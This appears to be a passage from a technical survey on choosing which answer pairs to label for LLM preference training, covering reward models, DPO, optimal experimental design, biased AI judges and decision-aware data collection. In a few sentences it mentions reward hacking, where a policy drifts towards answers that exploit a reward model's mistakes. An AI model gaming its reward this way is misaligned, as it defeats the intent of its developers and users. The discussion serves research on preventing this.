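In Bayesian optimization, a researcher usually sees each result before choosing the next test. A company that trains a language model more often has to choose thousands of comparisons before anyone labels them. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) explain in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* that companies often work in batches because coordinating annotators is costly. Generating answers is much cheaper than labelling them, so a company can produce many answers to each prompt and pay people to compare only some of the pairs. Eight answers, for example, make 28 pairs.

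### From comparisons to a model

The usual method has two stages. First, the company trains a *reward model*, which predicts how much people will like an answer. This is typically a copy of the language model that outputs a single score instead of a next word. Liu and colleagues show that if the score is a weighted sum of the model's internal features, learning the weights from comparisons is logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. One common model with 7 billion parameters has 4,096 such features.

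Second, the company adjusts the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the version it started with, the *reference model*. Let the policy π give the probability of each answer y to each prompt x, and let π₀ be the reference policy. The aim is to maximise

J(π) = E( r(x, y) ) − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, a policy can drift towards answers that exploit mistakes in the reward model. The best policy has an exact formula:

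π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β ).

Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and people's reward for the first is higher by 1. The best policy then gives the first answer 73% of the time if β is 1, and 88% of the time if β is 0.5.

*Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model by using this formula in reverse. If a policy is the best one for some reward function, the difference in reward between answers A and B must be

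β log[ π(A) π₀(B) / ( π(B) π₀(A) ) ].

DPO adjusts the policy until these implied differences predict people's choices as well as possible under the Bradley–Terry model.

In either case the final action is a policy, and its regret is J(π*) − J(π), which equals β KL(π ‖ π*). In the example with β = 1, a model that still gave each answer half the time would have a regret of 0.12. The decision-based school can therefore use this regret as its loss, even though nobody has listed the decisions users will make with the answers.

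### Choosing comparisons for their information

Early work on learning from human feedback chose comparisons by *ensemble disagreement*. Researchers trained several reward models and asked people about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, call this a crude approximation to information gain and report that its inventors found it made results worse on some tasks.

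One weakness is that equal gaps between models' predictions can carry different amounts of information. Suppose two equally plausible models give the first response a 50% and a 70% chance of winning one comparison, and an 80% and a 100% chance of winning another. The predictions are 20 points apart in both cases, but the first comparison gives 0.03 bits about which model is right and the second gives 0.11, because the second outcome is less noisy. BALD subtracts this noise, so it would rank the second comparison higher.

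D-optimal design is the other common choice. Let z be the difference in features between two answers, p the predicted chance that the first wins, and H the information matrix from the comparisons so far. Adding the new comparison multiplies the determinant of H by

1 + p(1 − p) zᵀH⁻¹z.

The last part, zᵀH⁻¹z, is the variance of the estimated difference in reward. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when both answers are equally likely to win and about 0.05 when one wins 95% of the time. A learner that picks comparisons one by one therefore favors pairs whose reward difference is uncertain but where neither answer is almost sure to win. When the variance of the reward difference is small, BALD's score is about ½ p(1 − p) zᵀH⁻¹z, so the two methods rank pairs in nearly the same order.

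In 2024, Subhojyoti Mukherjee and colleagues developed Dope, which uses D-optimal design to learn how people rank a list of items. Branislav Kveton and colleagues adapted D-optimal design to DPO in 2025, with a guarantee on the error in the predicted log-odds. Neither method's guarantee covers how good the trained policy is.

Cercola and colleagues tested a different rule, which pairs a promising answer with a rival. The rival can be the answer whose chance of winning is most uncertain, another strong answer, or a compromise between the two. After 1,400 comparisons on a very small language model, the reward model predicted 59.6% of choices correctly with uncertain rivals, 59.3% with strong ones and 59.7% with an even mixture, compared with 56.1% for random pairs. These figures are averages over three runs, and another AI model supplied the labels. Choosing pairs deliberately seems to have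 helped, but it hardly mattered whether the rule favoured uncertainty or quality. With 3,500 comparisons, accuracy was 63.5% with strong rivals and 58.7% with uncertain ones, but only in a single run. The experiments measured the reward model's accuracy and did not evaluate the policy.

### Which errors change the policy

Han and colleagues worked out how the choice of comparisons affects the trained policy. The learner generates a pool of answers to each prompt, decides how often to compare each pair, collects n labels and trains a policy π̂ with DPO. Two matrices determine how good π̂ is.

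The first matrix, Σ, describes what the comparisons reveal. It is the average of ggᵀ over the chosen comparisons, where g lists, for each pair, how much the implied difference in reward would change if each parameter of the policy changed slightly. The second matrix, I, describes how the parameters affect the probabilities of answers. It is the average of ssᵀ over the answers that the best policy would give, where s lists how much the log-probability of an answer would change with each parameter.

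The theorem has two halves. If n is large enough, then with high probability

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (C / n) tr(I Σ⁺),

where C does not depend on which comparisons the learner chose. And for any method of turning the labels into a policy, not just DPO, the average regret over a smooth prior satisfies

E( J(π*) − J(π̂) ) ≥ (β / 2n) E( tr(I Σ⁺) ).

Σ⁺ inverts Σ only in the directions that comparisons can reveal, so it leaves out each prompt's overall reward level.

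The proof has three steps. The first relates errors in the parameters to regret, which is β times a divergence between two policies. For a small parameter error Δ, that divergence is close to ½ ΔᵀIΔ, so an error in a direction that barely changes the policy adds almost no regret. The second step shows that DPO's errors have a covariance of roughly Σ⁺/n, as in an ordinary regression, so the average of ΔᵀIΔ is roughly tr(I Σ⁺)/n. The third step uses the van Trees inequality, which limits how accurate any estimate can be when the unknown has a prior, to show that no other way of using the same labels could make the regret shrink at a better rate.

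The learner should therefore choose comparisons that make tr(I Σ⁺) small. This is a weighted-trace design like the one for the traveller's flights, with I in place of W. A D-optimal design would maximise the determinant of Σ without using I. Here the reward, the reference model and the penalty together determine the weights, so the designer does not have to invent them.

The trace has a simple meaning when there is one prompt with a fixed list of answers and a separate parameter for each. Apart from a constant factor,

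tr(I Σ⁺) = Σ πᵢ πⱼ Vᵢⱼ,

where the sum on the right runs over all pairs of answers, πᵢ is the probability of answer i under the best policy, and Vᵢⱼ measures how imprecisely the comparisons determine the difference in reward between i and j. An imprecise difference matters only if the policy would often give both answers.

Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B 49% of the time each and answer C 2% of the time. Suppose also that people like all three almost equally, so the best policy is close to the reference model. The learner could compare all three pairs equally often, which is the D-optimal design, sample pairs from the reference model, or minimise the trace.

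| How the learner chooses pairs | A with B | A with C | B with C | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the reference model produces them | 94% | 3% | 3% | 0.59 |
| D-optimal design | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.52 |
| Smallest trace | 74% | 13% | 13% | 0.38 |

The D-optimal design uses two thirds of its labels on C, an answer that users will rarely see. Copying the reference model gives C too few labels, which leaves its reward so uncertain that C adds a lot of error despite its 2% share.

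The theorem doesn't rank every pair of designs, because C is not equal to β/2 and a slightly smaller trace therefore need not produce a better policy. Han and colleagues also leave the factor p(1 − p) out of Σ. They can do this because they assume bounded rewards, which keep the factor within fixed limits that the constants absorb. But the factor for a comparison with a reward difference of 3 is less than a fifth of the factor when the rewards are equal, so two designs with the same trace can differ noticeably in practice.

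The quantity I also depends on the best policy, which is unknown in advance, so Han and colleagues use the reference model in its place. They prove that the resulting design is nearly as good as the ideal one when the two policies' parameters are close, and that the difference between the designs' performance approaches zero as the distance between the parameters does.

### Tests on synthetic problems and on text

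In their first simulations, Han and colleagues knew the true rewards, so they could calculate the regret exactly. The design based on the reference model did almost as well as the ideal one. Choosing pairs uniformly needed more labels to do as well, and sampling pairs from the reference model did badly. In the simplest simulation, where the rewards were close together and the reference model strongly favoured some answers, sampling from the reference model hardly improved with more labels.

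They then compared the trace design with Dope and with ActiveDPO, a 2025 method that estimates rewards from the language model being trained. Each of 200 prompts had 16 candidate answers, and each answer had 12 features. The trace design had the lowest average regret at every budget, 4% to 44% below Dope and 58% to 61% below ActiveDPO. The comparison with Dope is the most relevant here because it tests a policy-based criterion against an information-based one on the same problem. A 4% advantage would rarely justify extra effort, but 44% is large. ActiveDPO was at a disadvantage because it normally learns from answers as they arrive, and the researchers made it choose all its comparisons in one batch.

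The first test on real text used GPT-2-large, a small model by current standards, and film reviews from IMDb. A sentiment classifier supplied the reward. In one version, the learner had 1,000 prompts with two answers each and chose 175 pairs to label. In the other, it had 175 prompts with eight answers each and chose one pair per prompt. In both versions, policies trained on the chosen pairs earned more reward for a given distance from the reference model.

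The second test used a model with 2.8 billion parameters and Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons about helpful and harmless answers. The learner picked 80,400 or 96,480 of the 160,800 pairs, and GPT-4.1 judged the trained model's answers against the answers people had preferred in the dataset. The model trained on the trace design's pairs won more often with both numbers of pairs and at three levels of randomness in its answers.

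Both text experiments compared the design with an arbitrary selection of pairs, such as the first 175. The results show that the design works outside the theory's assumptions, which include a policy of a particular mathematical form that can represent the best policy exactly. Han and colleagues compared the design with D-optimal design only in simulation, so the text experiments don't show that it is the better of the two on text.

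A learner can also control which answers are generated before choosing among them. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues' 2025 method, PILAF, does this for training that alternates between collecting labels and updating the model. Training on comparisons moves the parameters in the direction that best predicts people's choices, which may not be the direction that most improves J. PILAF generates answers so that the two directions align. Like Han and colleagues' trace design, it judges data by their effect on the policy, but the trace design works before any labels are collected, on a pool of answers the reference model has already produced.

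### Comparisons labelled by a biased judge

Companies often save money by having another AI model judge the answers, but these judges can have systematic biases, such as a preference for a certain style. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, point out that checking the judge against people on a typical sample is not enough, because the learner then selects comparisons that are not typical. Suppose a judge favours long answers. In a typical sample, the more accurate answer may be the longer one about half the time, so the bias roughly cancels out. But if the learner mostly selects pairs in which the more accurate answer is longer, the judge's preference for length will make accuracy look more important to people than it is.

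Du and colleagues add the bias to the Bradley–Terry model. If X is the difference in features between two answers, θ the weights that people give them, W the features that trigger the bias and a its unknown strength, the judge prefers the first answer with log-odds of

Xᵀθ + Wᵀa.

People's own labels have log-odds of Xᵀθ. When the learner estimates θ and a together, the information about θ falls from A to

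A − C D⁻¹ Cᵀ,

where A is the information about θ if the learner knew the bias, D is the information about the bias, and C measures how far the two overlap. Their design then minimises the trace of G times the inverse of this reduced information, where G measures how much each error in θ would change the policy. This is the same kind of criterion as tr(I Σ⁺), but it includes the factor p(1 − p), and the theory is more exact. In large samples, no estimator can have a lower worst-case regret near a given set of true values than half this trace divided by n, and they construct one that achieves it.

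They also prove that ignoring the bias when choosing comparisons can be strictly worse than accounting for it. In a version of their example, θ is the single weight that people put on accuracy. In the first kind of pair, the accurate answer is longer, and the judge's log-odds are 4θ + 2a. In the second kind, it is shorter, and the log-odds are 2θ − 4a. A learner that ignores the bias when choosing selects only the first kind, because θ has a larger multiplier there. Its data then can't distinguish a judge who values accuracy from one who likes length. The better design takes a third of its pairs from the second kind. With equal numbers of human and judge labels, the learner that ignores the bias when choosing has about 2.1 times the regret of this design, even if it corrects for the bias when fitting the model.

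The proof is about modelling the answers correctly, which both schools need to do. It does not show that choosing comparisons for their information is worse than choosing them for the policy. The example has only one unknown weight, so the policy is best when the estimate of that weight is most precise. A learner who maximised information about θ, after allowing for the bias, would therefore choose exactly the same pairs.

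Du and colleagues also tested the design on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models. They used 17 AI judges and 15 combinations of budgets for human and judge labels. They calculated the regret in the table relative to a reward function they had fitted to separate human data.

| How the learner chose comparisons | Regret (× 10⁻³) | Human choices predicted (%) |
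|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 13.42 | 57.10 |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22 |
| Policy-weighted, ignoring bias | 2.81 | 58.21 |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19 |
| Policy-weighted, allowing for bias | 1.99 | 58.27 |

Their design had 19% less regret than the D-optimal one and 29% less than the policy-weighted design that ignored the bias. The design that ignored the bias did worse than the D-optimal one, so weighting errors by their effect on the policy did not by itself beat an information-based rule. As in the robot experiments, the accuracy of the learned rewards predicted regret poorly. D-optimal design had half the regret of random selection, but the rewards learned from it predicted people's choices no better.

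Allowing for the bias can also make results worse. The learner has to learn which features trigger the bias from earlier data in which people and the judge labelled the same pairs. In a simulation with little such data, the design that ignored the bias did better. The two designs did about equally well when there were as many earlier examples as current judge labels, and the design that allowed for the bias did better when there were twice as many.

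### When clear contrasts work better than uncertain ones

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against both schools' usual methods. For each prompt, each of 30 language models wrote an answer, and the learner chose two answers for an AI judge to score on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. An ensemble of reward models used the labels so far to estimate each answer's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate. The researchers then used the finished datasets to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model.

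They tried three methods from research on *dueling bandits*, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks two options to compare. InfoMax picks the pair for which the chance of one answer beating the other is most uncertain. Double Thompson sampling draws two sets of plausible rewards at random and takes the best answer under each. MaxMinLCB takes an answer with a good worst-case chance of winning and pairs it with the rival against which that chance is lowest.

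They also designed two methods that look for a large gap in quality between answers. DRTS draws two sets of plausible rewards, then takes the best answer under one and the worst under the other. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one answer could plausibly beat the other by the widest margin. Finally, DeltaQwen always pairs an answer from a large Qwen model with one from a tiny Qwen model and assumes that the large model's answer is better, so it needs no judge.

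The table shows the improvement over the starting model. The first column of figures averages the results of four tests, covering mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and general quality. The second gives the results on a test of reward models.

| Method | Model trained with DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
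| MaxMinLCB | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | 0.137 | 0.100 |

All three bandit methods produced worse DPO models than random pairs. The two large-gap methods produced much better ones, and with 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons they beat random selection with 60,000. But InfoMax did no worse than random selection for the reward model, so only the DPO results are evidence against seeking uncertainty.

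Melikidze and colleagues attribute the results to noise in the labels. When two answers are almost equally good, the label is close to random, whereas pairing a strong answer with a weak one gives a clear training signal. Their data support this explanation for two of the bandit methods. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found good answers, as they are meant to, but often paired two strong ones, so finding good answers was evidently not enough.

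InfoMax probably went wrong for a related reason. It treats the uncertainty about each answer separately, adds it up, and then calculates the resulting range for the chance that the first answer wins. Suppose the difference in reward between two answers is uncertain by 1 either way. If the best estimate of the difference is 0, the first answer's chance of winning could be from 27% to 73%. If the best estimate is 3, the range is only 88% to 98%. So when all answers are equally uncertain, InfoMax favours pairs whose estimated rewards are close.

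Maximising information gain about a reward model's weights need not mean choosing close comparisons. Suppose the reward is a single feature multiplied by a weight of about 1. If two answers differ by z on that feature, and the better one wins with probability p, comparing them gives information about the weight in proportion to z² p(1 − p). This is 0.01 when z is 0.2, peaks at 0.44 when z is 2.4 and p is 92%, and falls to 0.09 when z is 6. A learner who wanted to know the weight would therefore choose fairly clear contrasts too, so the results are stronger evidence against InfoMax's measure of uncertainty than against information gain in general.

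DeltaQwen produced the best DPO model without collecting any preferences, so the four tests must largely reward general ability, which a small model can pick up by imitating a larger one. The reward model trained on DeltaQwen's data was by far the worst. The results also depend on the training algorithm. With IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, the large-gap methods stayed among the best, but random pairs and double Thompson sampling also did well given enough data, while DeltaQwen did much worse. The experiment is good evidence about how to build a dataset for DPO but weaker evidence about how to find out what people want.

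### Regret during collection and regret afterwards

Two of the bandit methods aim to minimise regret, so their failure might look like a failure of the decision-based approach. But they minimise cumulative regret, not the regret of the final choice. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define a regret of this kind as

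Σ [ P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′) ],

where the sum runs over all rounds of data collection. In each round, y is the current policy's answer, y′ is the answer that people compare it with, and y* is an answer from the best policy.

This measure suits a chatbot that learns from its customers, because they have to read its answers. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, only the AI judge read the answers, so a bad one did no harm and could make the comparison more useful. The relevant regret was that of the finished policy, J(π*) − J(π̂), which the learner incurs only after data collection ends.

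Even a learner that people use while it is still learning can't produce only the answers it currently rates highest. Zhang and colleagues warn that a policy may rate a kind of answer too low after a few unlucky comparisons and then produce it too rarely for new data to correct the error. Their method adds a bonus for answers whose features differ from those in past comparisons. The bonus shrinks as the learner gathers data on answers with those features.

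The trace design chooses pairs by their expected effect on the finished policy's regret. None of the methods in *ActiveUltraFeedback* did this, and Han and colleagues did not test their design against methods that seek large gaps. Their theory treats DPO as a statistical estimator that gets every parameter right with enough data. If DPO's success in practice depends more on contrast between answers than on accurate estimates of reward, the trace may be a poor guide to which dataset is best.

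### Putting every pair in the right order

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* recommends asking people to compare closely matched answers, which is almost the opposite of what *ActiveUltraFeedback* recommends. It also has a different aim: the learner has to predict which answer people prefer in every pair on a list, and each mistake counts the same.

The paper criticises D-optimal design and the related G-optimal design for considering only how uncertain each predicted reward difference is. G-optimal design minimises the largest variance of any of these differences. Suppose the learner estimates one difference as 3, give or take 2, and another as 0.2, give or take 0.5. The first estimate is more uncertain, but its whole range is above zero, so it is already clear which answer is better. The second range includes zero, so either answer could be better. The paper's simpler method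 scores each pair by its margin of error minus the size of the estimated difference, which gives −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second, and chooses the pair with the highest score for the next question.

The new method can need far fewer questions than G-optimal design. Suppose there are d unrelated pairs, all with a reward difference of 1 except for one with a small difference ε. G-optimal design spreads its questions almost evenly across the pairs, so it needs on the order of d/ε² questions, whereas the new method needs about d + 1/ε². With 20 pairs and an ε of 0.1, these formulas give 2,000 and 120 questions, ignoring constants and logarithms. A more elaborate version of the method has a guarantee whose main term matches a lower limit for any method, up to a factor that depends on how large the reward differences can be.

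About 100 of those 120 questions compare the closest pair, where a mistake would harm a user the least. A company that only wanted the best answer to each prompt would have little reason to pay for them. The paper argues, however, that a reward model should do more than identify the best answer, since a model that correctly identifies the best of three answers may still misrank the other two.

On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, the simpler method predicted people's choices more accurately than five alternatives, averaged over 50 runs. D-optimal design did well at first but improved slowly after that. Choosing the pair with the smallest estimated difference started slowly but nearly caught up. The new score combines the signals these two methods use.

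The researchers also used the reward models to pick the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models rated the new method's picks higher than those of every alternative, although the advantage over D-optimal design was small and some of the differences were within the margin of error. This test is closer to a real decision, but the language model that wrote the answers never changed, so the paper leaves open how much a more accurate reward model improves a language model trained on it.

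## When the decision loss is wrong or someone else decides

To choose questions by their value, a learner has to write down a loss and assume that whoever hears the answer will act on it in the best way. The loss or the assumption can be wrong even if the learner understands perfectly how people answer questions. For example, a host can misjudge how much an allergic reaction matters, and a company that learns what its customers want may hand the results to another team, which decides by its own rules.

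### A host who understates the harm

Suppose the host now thinks there is a 20% chance that the guest prefers coffee to tea, and a 30% chance of a nut allergy. The payoffs are the same as before, but the host mistakenly writes down −0.5 instead of −100 for serving nuts to an allergic guest.

With that figure, the nut dish seems to have an expected worth of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 6.85, so the host would serve it without asking. A truthful answer about the allergy would raise this to 7, so the question seems to be worth only 0.15. The drink question is worth 0.2, because a host who doesn't ask will pour tea and be wrong one time in five. So the host asks about the drink. With the right figure, the nut dish has an expected worth of −23, and the allergy question is worth 7.

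| Query | Information gain (bits) | Value with the wrong figure | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tea or coffee?" | 0.722 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "Nut allergy?" | 0.881 | 0.15 | 7 |

If somebody corrects the figure before dinner, the host serves the right drink and the safe dish, and the expected utility is 1. Otherwise, the host serves the right drink with the nut dish, and the expected utility is −22. Asking about the allergy gives an expected utility of 7.8 whether or not the figure is corrected, because even a host who puts the harm at 0.5 would serve the safe dish to a guest known to be allergic.

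A host who maximises information asks the right question here because information gain is calculated without the faulty figure. But with the original prior, a 10% chance of an allergy, the host would still ask about the drink.

The host would also have to understate the harm by a factor of more than 150 to ask the wrong question. For any harm up to about 23, the calculated value of the allergy question is 0.3 times the harm the host enters, so it beats the drink question whenever that harm is above 0.67. Overstating the harm would do no damage, since the allergy question is worth 7 for any harm above 23.

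### How far off the weights can be

The host chose between two questions. A learner who divides many questions between several unknowns can go wrong by degrees. Suppose a learner has N questions with which to estimate two of a traveller's preferences, and starts with almost no idea of either. If n₁ questions are about the first and n₂ about the second, the variances of the estimates are proportional to 1/n₁ and 1/n₂. Squared errors in the first preference matter 100 times as much, so the learner should minimise

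100/n₁ + 1/n₂.

The best split follows the square roots of the weights, so the learner asks ten questions about the first preference for every one about the second. A learner who believes the weights are r to 1 will split the questions √r to 1 instead. Multiplied by N, the weighted error is then

101 + 100/√r + √r.

| Assumed ratio of importance | Share of questions about the first preference | Weighted error × N |
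|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 (correct) | 91% | 121 |
| 10 to 1 | 76% | 136 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 97% | 136 |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 202 |
| 1 to 100 | 9% | 1,101 |

The equal split is also the D-optimal one, so it is what a learner who maximised information would choose. Using the assumed weights beats it when 100/√r + √r is less than 101, which we can rewrite as

(√r − 1)(√r − 100) < 0.

This holds for any r between 1 and 10,000. The learner therefore does better than the information-based split as long as it knows which preference matters more and doesn't overestimate the ratio by more than a factor of 100. For a true ratio of R, the range runs from 1 to R². If the true ratio is only 2, the range is just 1 to 4, but there is also little to gain, because the best split reduces the error by only 3%.

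Getting the order backwards is much more serious. With the ratio reversed, the weighted error is nine times the minimum and more than five times the error from the equal split. If the learner must either trust its weights completely or ignore them, it should trust them only if the chance that they are reversed is below about 8%.

### Data collected for the wrong loss

Huang and colleagues measured the effect of a mismatch by choosing data to reduce one loss and testing the resulting predictions under another. In their first experiment, the learner predicted the height of a curve. It started with three measured points and chose 25 more to reduce either the squared error or the squared error multiplied by exp(z), where z is the true height. The figures are averages over 25 runs.

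| How the learner chose points | Squared error | Weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.92 | 343 |
| To reduce squared error | 0.34 | 107 |
| To reduce weighted squared error | 1.59 | 72 |

A learner who prepares for the weighted loss and then faces the ordinary one does worse than a learner who measured at random. The opposite mistake is much milder. Data collected for the ordinary loss have a weighted error about 50% above the minimum, but less than a third of the error with random data. The extreme weighting helps to explain the difference. The curve's tallest peak is about 17 units high, so an error there counts more than ten million times as much as an error where the curve is at zero. A learner preparing for the weighted loss therefore measures closely where the curve is high and neglects the rest.

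Matching the data to the loss also helped on real data. Huang and colleagues used three small datasets, on the consistency of concrete, the resistance of yacht hulls and the price of property, and gave more weight to errors on low values. On each dataset, the learner that collected data for a given loss did best on that loss. On the property data they also tried the Linex loss, which rises exponentially with overestimates but only about linearly with underestimates. In its simplest form, the loss is 4.4 for a prediction that is 2 too high and 1.1 for one that is 2 too low. Collecting data for the wrong one of the two losses often led to about ten times the error.

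These experiments show that a mismatch can make decisions much worse, but they don't measure how often people misstate their losses. Huang and colleagues set the weights in advance using simple rules and do not claim that these weights are right for the datasets.

They also prove that, for the losses their method covers, weighting the loss has the same effect on the choice of data as changing the prior. The town in the earlier example should count squared errors three times as heavily if the river crests at 10 metres. If it forgets, it will choose the same measurements as a town that uses the right weights but puts the odds of the high flood at a third of what they should be. A wrong weight is therefore about as dangerous as getting the odds wrong by the same factor. This weakens the argument that people should avoid stating a loss because they might get it wrong, since every learner in this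 framework, including one who maximises information, has to state a prior and could get that wrong too.

Some changes to the loss hardly affect the best question. Go and colleagues planned their simulated quarantines and drug doses under two definitions of safety. One required the plan to stay within its limits with a certain probability, such as 90%. The other required the average of the worst cases to stay within the limits. The best times to measure fell in roughly the same broad range under both definitions, so an official who can't decide between them can still choose a day to count infections. But both definitions used the same costs and limits, so switching between them was a much smaller change than reversing the importance of two preferences.

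### When somebody else acts on the answer

Sometimes the loss is right but the learner doesn't choose the action. Iqbal and Rainforth describe the other decision maker by a rule π, which turns the answer y into an action. The rule can be a person's judgement, a legal requirement, a statistical test or a trained computer model. They call the learner's expected loss under this rule the *usage risk*:

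usage risk of q = E( L(π(y), θ) ).

It has two parts:

usage risk of q = R(q) + incompatibility cost of q.

R(q) is the Bayes risk, which assumes the best possible use of the answer. The *incompatibility cost* is the average extra loss incurred because the rule uses the answer differently. If the task is to estimate a number under squared error, it is the average squared distance between the rule's estimate and the learner's posterior mean.

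The incompatibility cost depends on the question, so a learner can reduce it by asking a question whose answer the other person will use well. A learner who ignores that person's decision rule loses at most the incompatibility cost of the question they pick. They may lose nothing, even if the rule is poor, when this cost is the same for every question.

More information can make the outcome worse. Suppose a cook serves the nut dish whenever the chance of an allergy is below 20%, although the host's values justify it only below 1 in 11. The chance of an allergy is 30%, so without a test the cook serves the safe dish, which is worth 0. The host can order a test that flags 75% of allergic guests and 39% of the others. After a flag, the chance is 45% and the cook still serves the safe dish. Without a flag, which happens half the time, the chance is 15% and the cook serves nuts, with an expected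 worth of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. The test therefore lowers the expected worth of the dish from 0 to −3.25, even though it provides 0.08 bits of information. If the host decided, the test would do no harm, because the host would serve the safe dish after either result.

Iqbal and Rainforth consider an unknown with finitely many values and a rule that depends only on the learner's posterior. They prove that more informative data never raise the usage risk if the expected loss from the rule's action is a concave function of the learner's beliefs. If it isn't concave, some more informative experiment does raise the risk. The cook's expected loss isn't concave, because it rises as the chance of an allergy approaches 20% and then drops suddenly when the cook switches to the safe dish.

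The generalised entropy of every loss is concave, as are Shannon's entropy and DeGroot's other measures of uncertainty. When a rule has a non-concave curve like the cook's, neither information gain nor the ordinary value of information under any loss can rank all experiments correctly. The learner has to include the other person's rule in the calculation.

The other person may also be a careful statistician who uses a different model. *Bayesian decision-theoretic design of experiments under an alternative model* (2019) finds that the designer's expected loss is then at least as high as it would be if the statistician used the designer's model, and that pairs of losses that normally recommend the same experiment can disagree. One loss in each pair rewards only a precise posterior, while the other also rewards an accurate estimate, and the wrong model can produce a precise posterior around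 the wrong value.

### Regulators, consumers and cautious managers

Iqbal and Rainforth tested their approach on a simulated trial of a therapy that might help every patient or only some of them. The company's prior already favoured the therapy. If the regulator had shared the company's beliefs and goals, approval without any trial would have been worth 87.5 million euros on average, and the best one-stage trial would have been worth only 75.5 million after its costs. Judged by the value of information, the trial was therefore not worth running. But a real regulator requires a statistical test, so a company that skipped the trial would never get approval and would earn nothing. A one-stage trial planned for the regulator's test was worth about 52 million, and a trial that could change course halfway was worth about 58 million.

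They also planned the trial for one statistical test and then applied another, which cost only about 0.2 million euros. The company needed to know that the regulator would require a test, but the choice between these two tests hardly mattered.

In another experiment, a manufacturer inspects a batch of goods to persuade a sceptical consumer. The batch has 16 zones, and each inspection destroys eight units from one of them. The manufacturer can make up to 30 inspections, losing 0.004 for each, and loses 1 if the consumer rejects a good batch or accepts a bad one. The manufacturer thinks that 60% of batches are good, while the consumer thinks that 40% are. The consumer also suspects four of the zones and accepts the batch only if at least 80% sure that it is good.

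| How the manufacturer chose inspections | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Action-BED, stopping when it chose | 0.648 |
| Random, all 30 inspections | 0.524 |
| Information gain, all 30 inspections | 0.432 |
| Action-BED, all 30 inspections | 0.414 |
| Usage-aware | 0.265 |

Action-BED trained its inspections for the manufacturer's own decision and stopped when more evidence was unlikely to improve that decision enough to justify its cost. It stopped before the fifteenth inspection on 73% of batches, too early to convince the consumer, who accepted fewer than 1% of them. A manufacturer who inspected nothing would have lost only 0.6, because the consumer would have rejected every batch, including the 60% that were good.

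The usage-aware method made 96% of its first five inspections in the four zones the consumer suspected, compared with 15% for Action-BED. It also kept inspecting until the consumer's decision was settled. Its loss was 36% lower than the next best method's.

Action-BED did badly in the table mainly because it stopped too soon. When it had to make all 30 inspections, it did slightly better than the information-based method, although the difference was within the variation between training runs. The experiment is strong evidence for modelling the consumer, but it doesn't show that either of the two usual criteria, information gain and value of information, is safer when somebody else decides.

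Iqbal and Rainforth show that the consumer has some protection when the manufacturer chooses inspections to persuade them. A consumer who sees every result and has the right model of how defects arise will reach the right posterior, whatever the manufacturer's reasons for choosing those inspections. If the consumer also takes the Bayes act, they can expect to do at least as well as they would with no inspections. The consumer loses this protection if the manufacturer hides some of the results.

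A third experiment compared the two usual criteria more directly. A learner makes 24 noisy measurements of 16 candidates, such as drug compounds, and a manager then picks one or keeps the existing option. The manager considers only candidates whose estimated benefit is more than κ standard deviations above zero. When κ is 0, the manager makes the same choice as the learner would. As κ increased, usage risk rose much faster for the ordinary knowledge gradient than for a version adapted to the manager, and the information-based method did even worse. With κ at 3, the adapted version cut the incompatibility cost by two thirds but had a slightly higher Bayes risk.

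Information gain did badly because the learner maximizes it by spreading measurements evenly, which gives each candidate one or two. After two measurements, the standard deviation of an estimate is 0.47, so a manager with a κ of 3 ignores every candidate with an estimated benefit below 1.4. After ten measurements, the standard deviation is 0.23 and the threshold falls to about 0.7. A learner choosing measurements for this manager should therefore concentrate them on a few promising candidates.

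### Forgotten side effects, new surroundings and other planners

A learner that uses regret as its loss doesn't need a figure for each harm, but the designer can still be wrong about the environment, the planner or what the person might care about.

A side effect that the designer forgets is an extreme case of a wrong loss. Suppose the host forgets about allergies and values the nut dish at 10 for every guest. The allergy question then has a calculated value of zero, and the host would serve nuts even after hearing that the guest was allergic. Information about a forgotten harm is useful only if someone notices the mistake in time. If nobody corrects the payoffs, choosing the more informative question doesn't help, since the expected utility is −22.2 after the allergy question and −22 after the drink question. If somebody corrects them before dinner, it is 7.8 after the allergy question and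 1 after the drink question.

Even that assumes the allergy was among the unknowns. A designer who forgets that people dislike noisy robots will probably leave noise out of the reward function. The learner then has no uncertainty about how much the owner minds noise, so no question can reduce it. Choosing questions by information gain can make up for a loss that gives a feature the wrong weight, but not for a model that omits the feature.

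*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts with a reward function that may be wrong and uses human feedback to correct it. The main term in its upper bound on total regret grows with the square root of the number of feedback rounds, so the average regret per round can fall as feedback accumulates. The proof compares policies by their features, so it doesn't cover side effects that no feature represents.

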